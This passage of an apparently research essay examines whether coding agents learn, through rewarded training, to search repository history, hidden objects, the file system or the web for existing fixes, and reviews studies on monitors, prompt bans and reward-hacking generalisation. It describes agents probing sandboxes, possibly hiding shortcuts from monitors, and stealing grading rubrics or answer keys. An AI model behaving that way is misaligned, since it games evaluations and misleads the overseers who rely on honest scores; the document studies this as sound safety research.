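| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5 | 65.0 | 77.8 | 65.7 |
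| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7 | 66.3 | 74.5 | 67.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.4 | 50.3 | 54.0 | 50.4 |

On average, clean passes rose from 40.2% to 60.5%, while flagged passes fell from 28.6% to 0.6%. The rise in clean passes, which the team presents as a gain in clean performance, overstates any gain in ability because the model trained without a monitor gets no credit for its flagged passes. It could probably have achieved some of those without a shortcut. The team also reports that clean performance collapsed late in the unmonitored run. The model may have become worse at repairing bugs, or it may have started looking up fixes it could still have worked out.

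Flagged passes nearly disappeared, which could mean that the model stopped taking shortcuts or that it learned to hide them from the monitor. The total pass rate also fell, by 7.7 points on average and by 12.2 on SWE-bench Verified. If the model had only hidden its shortcuts, it would probably have kept most of those passes, so the monitor seems to have reduced the shortcuts themselves. Some may still be hidden, and rescoring both models in sealed environments would be a better test.

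## Whether rewarded look-ups become a general habit

Coding agents often search for a fix even in repositories that no longer contain one. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Yuntao Gui calls this a "learned shortcut", which models acquired in training environments that leaked answers. If he is right, sealing a benchmark corrects the score but leaves the habit in the model, which may carry it into other work. The full argument has five steps:

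1. Training environments contained the fixes.
2. Agents that looked up these fixes earned rewards.
3. The rewards made look-ups more frequent.
4. The trained models still try to look up answers where there are none.
5. They do the same in tasks that have nothing to do with repositories.

Most of these statements have decent evidence when taken separately, but it is much harder to show that the rewards caused the behaviour researchers later observed.

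### Leaked fixes that earned rewards

Several developers have found fixes in their own training repositories. *Avalon-M1* reports that 519 of 2,698 MiMo coding tasks (about 19%) still had the finished implementation on the main branch. Answers also leaked outside git. In 60 training environments, the agent received some form of the reference solution, most often because feedback, tool results or error messages contained more than they should have.

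*Maco-RL* reports that in one early run on CodeWorld, its set of feature-building tasks, agents used leaked code in 12.33% of all rollouts but in 42.84% of rewarded rollouts. If both figures describe the same rollouts, those that used leaked code were about 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as those that didn't. The tasks with leaks may also have been easier, which would explain part of the difference.

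The evidence that training increased look-ups is weaker. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* and Adams and colleagues all describe look-ups by models in training, but none reports a second training run in which look-ups were not rewarded.

Without that comparison, the increase could be a side effect of training, because reinforcement learning tends to make agents work longer. In *SWE-Master* (2026), a study of training an open coding agent, reinforcement learning moved run lengths closer to the 150-turn limit and made the agent run many more commands and edits. An agent that runs more commands will probably look at the history more often, even if looking has never been rewarded.

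The Qwen team's comparison of two training runs in *The Verification Horizon* is better evidence. Flagged passes nearly disappeared when a monitor penalised them, so the way training treated shortcuts made a large difference. But one run rewarded shortcuts and the other penalised them, so the comparison doesn't show how often the model would have taken shortcuts if training had done neither.

### Twenty tasks with no answer to find

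Gui was building training tasks and reading transcripts to see how frontier models approached the hard ones when he noticed the models searching the repositories for later commits. He then tested nine models on 20 tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. They came from a private collection that shares no tasks with the public benchmarks. Each model attempted each task three times, for a total of 540 runs.

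He removed all future commits and leftover objects from the repositories and blocked the network. The agents could read the code but not change it, so they ended with a plan or a proposed patch. All models had the same tools and instructions.

The first two levels of Gui's severity scale cover named commits and objects that no name leads to. At the third, more severe level, the agent leaves the repository and searches the rest of the file system for a newer copy of the source or the hidden tests, or probes its sandbox. Attempts to fetch the fix from the project's public site count as the lowest level.

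Nearly every model made such searches. Gui reports which kinds each model made on each task but not in how many of the three runs, so the attempt rate per run can't be calculated from his results. The table covers the second half of his task list, except for a task about a broken build, where looking through installed packages was part of the task. It counts the tasks, out of nine, on which each model searched at least once. The last column leaves out searches of the network and the file system.

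| Model | Any flagged search | Search of history or stored objects |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 8 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 5 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 0 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 |

Excluding Opus 4.8, which Gui treats as a baseline, the models searched in 35 of 72 model-task combinations, but they searched the repository's history or stored objects in only 16 of these. Some of the other flags are weak evidence. For example, GLM-5.3's only flag on one FFmpeg task was for listing system directories, such as the one for installed headers, which a C programmer might do for honest reasons.

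Models searched more on harder tasks. Gui measures difficulty by the standard deviation of the reward across repeated attempts, reasoning that a task with inconsistent results is at the edge of what models can do. Of the eight models other than Opus, two searched on a task with a standard deviation of 0.698, three at 0.796, six at 0.845 and seven at 1.025. No model searched when asked to correct a malformed email address in a copyright header or to add a file type to a list.

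Under this measure, a task that models always fail looks as easy as one they always solve, because both have a standard deviation of zero. Gui also chose tasks hard enough to provoke reward hacking, so the same models would presumably search less often on an ordinary mix of bugs.

According to Gui, agents usually begin honestly, turn to the repository's history when they get stuck, then move on to stored objects and finally to the file system. The two runs he describes in detail don't follow this order. In one, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to fix a bug in the Linux kernel's network code. It first looked for another copy of the kernel source on the machine, and only then checked whether the repository's origin had later commits. It then searched for unreachable objects, tried to contact the kernel's website, looked through cached packages, and finally settled on its own plan.

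In the other run, GLM-5.3-Flash recalled that FFmpeg's developers had fixed the bug and immediately tried to download the fixed code. When that failed, it checked the repository for other branches, found none, and worked out a fix from the code. The three levels therefore describe where agents look better than the order in which they look.

Opus 4.8 was flagged only once in 60 runs, for inspecting installed packages in the build task, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. He concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem that early reports described. Opus 4.8's result is the most surprising because, according to Jain, the same model retrieved the fix in most of its runs on SWE-Bench Pro.

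Chance can't explain this difference, because no attempts in 60 runs suggests a true rate below about 5% on tasks like Gui's. The two experiments differed in their tasks, prompts and agent software, and Gui's agents could not edit code. Any tendency Opus 4.8 has depends heavily on the situation, so finding no attempts in one environment is poor evidence that a model has lost the habit.

Gui argues that the shortcut is learned because different models use similar sequences of commands, and because any difference between them must come from training, since they all had the same software and instructions. The second point is true but too broad, since training includes everything that made the models what they are. His study observes finished models without varying their training, so it can show that they search sealed repositories, but not that they do so because look-ups were rewarded.

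MiMo-V2.6-Flash looks at first like a counterexample to his view, because it searched on three of the nine tasks in the table despite training designed to prevent this. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that during training Xiaomi's developers removed later commits, closed the network and explicitly told the model not to retrieve existing solutions. They had noticed a tendency towards reward hacking in early experiments, including an agent fixing pytest that installed a newer release to read its source. They turned such cases into training examples in which the model recognises its faulty reasoning and continues properly.

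At least two explanations would reconcile this with a learned shortcut. The model may have picked up the habit before the sealed training began, or the training may have leaked more than the developers thought. Gui cites a post in which the evaluation company Vals AI claims, in the title, that two-thirds of the model's coding tasks leak the answer. If that is right, MiMo-V2.6-Flash is very weak evidence about what sealed training does.

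### What changed when the prompt forbade look-ups

Ludwig and colleagues at NVIDIA also found frequent attempts in containers without future commits, and they varied the instructions. The table gives the percentage of runs in which their monitors detected an attempt to use any forbidden source, including the web and memory. "Multilingual" is SWE-bench Multilingual.

| Agent | Benchmark | Standard prompt, network on | Standard prompt, network off | Ban, network on | Ban, network off |
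|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | Multilingual | 60.7 | 58.7 | 14.2 | 13.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Multilingual | 84.7 | 83.3 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Multilingual | 90.1 | 91.0 | 13.8 | 13.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | DeepSWE | 89.1 | 86.7 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | DeepSWE | 55.5 | 56.6 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | DeepSWE | 74.6 | 73.5 | 4.7 | 3.8 |

Cutting off the network hardly changed how many runs included an attempt. The ban on look-ups reduced attempts by at least three-quarters in every row and nearly eliminated searches of the history. On SWE-bench Multilingual without a network, local-git attempts fell from 31–39% of runs to 4.7% for DeepSeek, 1.2% for GLM and 1.4% for Qwen. Most of the remaining attempts involved memory.

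The monitors raised some false alarms under the standard prompt and missed some attempts under the ban, so the true fall was probably smaller than the measured one. The researchers' own labels for Qwen's runs allow a rough correction, if the flagged and unflagged runs they read were typical. In runs without network access, the correction lowers Qwen's rate under the standard prompt from 91.0% to about 82% and raises its rate under the ban from 13.2% to about 15%. Both estimates rest on few labelled runs, but the fall is still large.

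These results allow two readings. One is that the models have a persistent tendency to look for existing answers, whether or not one is available. The other is that the standard prompt didn't forbid look-ups, and the agents mostly stopped once they were told not to use them.

The high attempt rates without a network are weaker evidence of persistence than they seem. An agent can't tell that a repository is sealed until it has looked, so one failed search shows only that it thought an answer might be there. A run like DeepSeek's in the kernel task, which kept trying new routes as each one failed, is much better evidence. DeepSWE provides some further evidence, because attempts were very common there even though the monitors found a successful look-up in only 6% to 17% of runs with the network on.

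The ban's effect doesn't rule out a habit either. A model rewarded for look-ups in training, always under prompts that didn't mention them, would have learned to look up answers unless told not to, which is how these agents behaved. Such a habit would be easy to suppress in a benchmark. It would matter more in ordinary use, where people rarely think to forbid agents from searching for hidden answers.

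Besides clarifying the rules, the ban warned that a solution based on outside help "will be DISCARDED regardless of its correctness". The agents may have stopped because they understood what the task required, or because copying would no longer earn a pass. Testing a prompt that states the rule without the warning would help separate these explanations. Instructions can also encourage look-ups. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, telling Qwen models to inspect the history made them display the fix far more often.

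### Other reasons why an agent might search

A member of the SWE-bench team guessed in 2025 that recent models used the loophole because they had learned reward hacking in training. But recent models can also run more commands before losing track of the task, and they know more about git, so they might find more leaks even if training hadn't taught them to reward hack.

Jain's results suggest that skill isn't the whole explanation. Sealing lowered the scores of newer Claude models more than those of older ones, but he found no such trend among GPT models, although they had also become more capable. The difference presumably has something to do with how the two companies train or instruct their models. But his figures measure how many points the models lost, not how often they searched. A model could search constantly and still lose few points if it could solve most tasks without searching.

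Skill can also reduce look-ups. If agents search mainly when they are stuck, a stronger model will search less on the same tasks. This may partly explain why Opus 4.8 hardly searched in Gui's study, while the two MiniMax models searched on eight of the nine tasks in the table.

Imitation of developers explains why agents know the commands better than it explains why they use them. A developer who searches for unreachable commits is usually trying to recover lost work, while the DeepSeek agent was searching in case "the target commit" still existed in the repository's origin.

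Models can also learn from other models' transcripts. *SWE-Master*, for example, was trained partly on transcripts produced by GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2. If such transcripts contain look-ups, a model trained on them can learn to do look-ups without ever being rewarded for one. Shared training transcripts could also explain why different models use similar commands. Gui takes this similarity as a sign that the models all learned from leaky environments.

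Some agents search for an existing fix because they recognise a test. In the kernel task, DeepSeek reasoned that this was a benchmark set-up, so the fix might still be present. It could have learned this from training tasks that leaked their answers, or from public discussions, which have described the flaw in detail since 2025. Recognising a test gives an agent a reason to expect an answer in the repository, but doesn't explain why it would rather find that answer than write its own.

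Pressure to finish is a more likely explanation. Jain saw more attempts when he told a model to work without stopping, and the agents in Gui's study typically started searching after an honest effort had stalled. Gui's read-only set-up may have added to the pressure, because an agent that can't edit the code or test an idea can do little except read.

Training can push a model toward shortcuts even without leaked answers. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that models trained without its detailed grading of code quality increasingly used workarounds that made tests more likely to pass, such as hiding errors and relaxing input checks, none of which required a look-up. A model trained this way might learn to try anything that could produce a pass, including searching the history. Like Gui's explanation, this one holds training responsible, but the cause would be the reward for passing tests in general, so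 sealing the training repositories would not remove the tendency.

### From one rewarded exploit to another

Models look for answers in other kinds of tasks too. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), by MIRI, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, collects several cases. The evaluation group METR found that Opus 4.6 tried to hack the reward in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, sometimes by trying to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. Anthropic documented 18 attempts by the same model to recover the answer key of BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult research questions. Two of those attempts succeeded. NIST, the US standards agency, has also described models looking up benchmark answers online.

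*Glasseek* (2026) measured how much such look-ups matter for web research agents. Several models became noticeably less accurate once the evaluators filtered out web pages with benchmark material and restricted access to files. The paper attributes part of the original scores to "incidental access", which seems a fair description. The purpose of web research is to find existing answers, so an agent that comes across the answer key may only be doing what it was asked to do.

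These cases show similar behaviour in different settings, but they don't show that it spread from one to the other. A model could have learned to search for answer keys while training on research questions, even if the coding repositories in its training had contained no answers to find. Showing that the behaviour spread would require an experiment in which a model is rewarded for one exploit and then tested for others.

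The best-known experiment of this kind is a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute describes it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a reproduction with open models. In the original study, models that discovered exploits while training on coding tasks later behaved badly in unrelated evaluations, though the researchers had told them about the exploits beforehand, either in the prompt or through documents written for the purpose.

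Later work has only partly confirmed this. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b learned to exploit their training tasks but showed no broader misbehaviour. It describes the institute's own results as inconsistent. The bad behaviour appeared mostly in the tests about disrupting a monitor and framing a colleague, where scores peaked at roughly 4% to 12% and varied widely between training runs.

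These studies ask whether an agent that cheats on tests becomes harmful in general. For look-ups, the narrower question is whether rewarding one shortcut makes a model take others. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that this depends on how similar the tasks are. After training that rewarded exploits, gpt-oss-20b cheated on 38% of the programming puzzles in a benchmark whose tests contradicted the instructions, up from 3%. Its cheating rate rose only slightly on the repository version of that benchmark and on a set of short written tasks.

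The study also tried to prevent this by first training models to have a good character. These models still cheated on coding tasks, but on the short written tasks, which looked nothing like the exploitable training environments, they cheated about half as often as gpt-oss-20b. Mixing more character training into the later stage did not reduce cheating on the coding benchmarks.

Whether the habit spreads also depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, and reports that reward hacking was unexpectedly hard to produce by reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry reward hacking from one problem to the next. When they instead fine-tuned models on examples of exploits, the GPT-OSS models generalised the behaviour much more readily. A result from one model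 family may therefore be weak evidence about another.

Some training tasks may spread exploits more than others. *SimHack* (2026) estimates how strongly rewarding an exploit on one problem raises the model's tendency to exploit other problems. The problems with the largest estimated effect were not simply the ones where the model cheated most often. In one of them, the model had to find the smallest number of steps for a calculation and returned the input number instead. The study doesn't test repository tasks, but if look-ups spread in the same way, a handful of leaky repositories could contribute more to the habit than their share of the training set suggests.

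None of the exploits in these training experiments closely resembles a history look-up. An agent that ends a program early with a success code, or returns a fixed answer, passes the test with code that doesn't work. Copying the reference fix produces working code, and the agent does it with commands that developers use every day, often without any sign that it considers this dishonest.

These differences could make a look-up habit spread more or less than the exploits that researchers have tested. A model might easily carry the habit over to other tasks, because searching for an existing solution is useful in so many of them. But if the model treats a look-up as ordinary research, rewarding it shouldn't teach the model to treat itself as an agent that cheats, so it may be less likely to tamper with tests or deceive people. The experiments on test-cheating can't show whether either effect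 occurs with look-ups.

### Matched training runs

To test Gui's view directly, researchers would train two copies of the same model on the same tasks, with the same prompts and rewards. One copy would work in repositories that still contain future history and the other in pruned ones, and neither could use the network. They would then give both copies new tasks in sealed repositories and compare how often each tried to look up the fix. They would also test the original model to see what training had added.

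If the copy trained with open history searched more than the other copy, the leaks would be the likely cause. If both copies searched more than the original model by about the same amount, longer runs or general pressure to pass would be better explanations. If the copies differed only when the prompt didn't mention look-ups, the training would have created a habit, but one that depends on the prompt. Testing both copies on web research, and on tasks where an agent could tamper with the tests, would show how far the habit spreads.

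A third copy could train with open history but earn no reward for a pass that used a fix from it. Comparing it with the other two would show whether finding fixes is enough to make an agent search for them, or whether the agent has to be rewarded for using them. With the network closed and the future commits known, a command-pattern filter could identify most of the passes that used such a fix.

On bugs that the model can't repair, only the copy with open history would ever earn a reward, so it would also receive more training. The researchers should reduce this imbalance by choosing tasks that the original model solves some of the time. If one copy searched in 20% of test runs and the other in 30%, about 290 runs of each would usually be enough to detect the difference. Training would take more compute than testing, because two training runs with identical settings can turn out differently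 and each version would need to be trained several times.

None of the studies above made this comparison, though some contain parts of it. *SWE-Master* blocked look-ups during training, then tested the model on SWE-bench Verified with and without git tools. The model scored 58.4% with them and 61.4% without, a difference that could easily be chance on 500 tasks. The paper attributes the lack of improvement to the model never having been exposed to look-ups, so that it didn't use git to find answers. That is plausible, but there is no second model trained with look-ups allowed for comparison. The test would also need repositories that still contained the fixes, because otherwise even a model with a strong look-up habit would have gained nothing.

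*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) is closer in design. It compares training with leaky and clean rewards, and the researchers chose their main analyses in advance. The leaks are weak tests that accept wrong programs. Before training, the researchers measured how leaky each task's tests were. This score predicted where the model later earned undeserved rewards, with a correlation of 0.80 across 216 tasks. The correlation was 0.79 after controlling for task difficulty.

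The paper interprets this as "inheritance, not instruction", meaning that the undeserved rewards came from flaws already in the tests, not from a model that had learned to seek them out. The same may not hold for repository history. A model that submits a wrong program can't see that the test will accept it, so the reward doesn't reinforce any particular act of cheating. But when an agent finds a fix with `git log --all`, the search is a step in the rollout, and the reward makes that step more likely next time.
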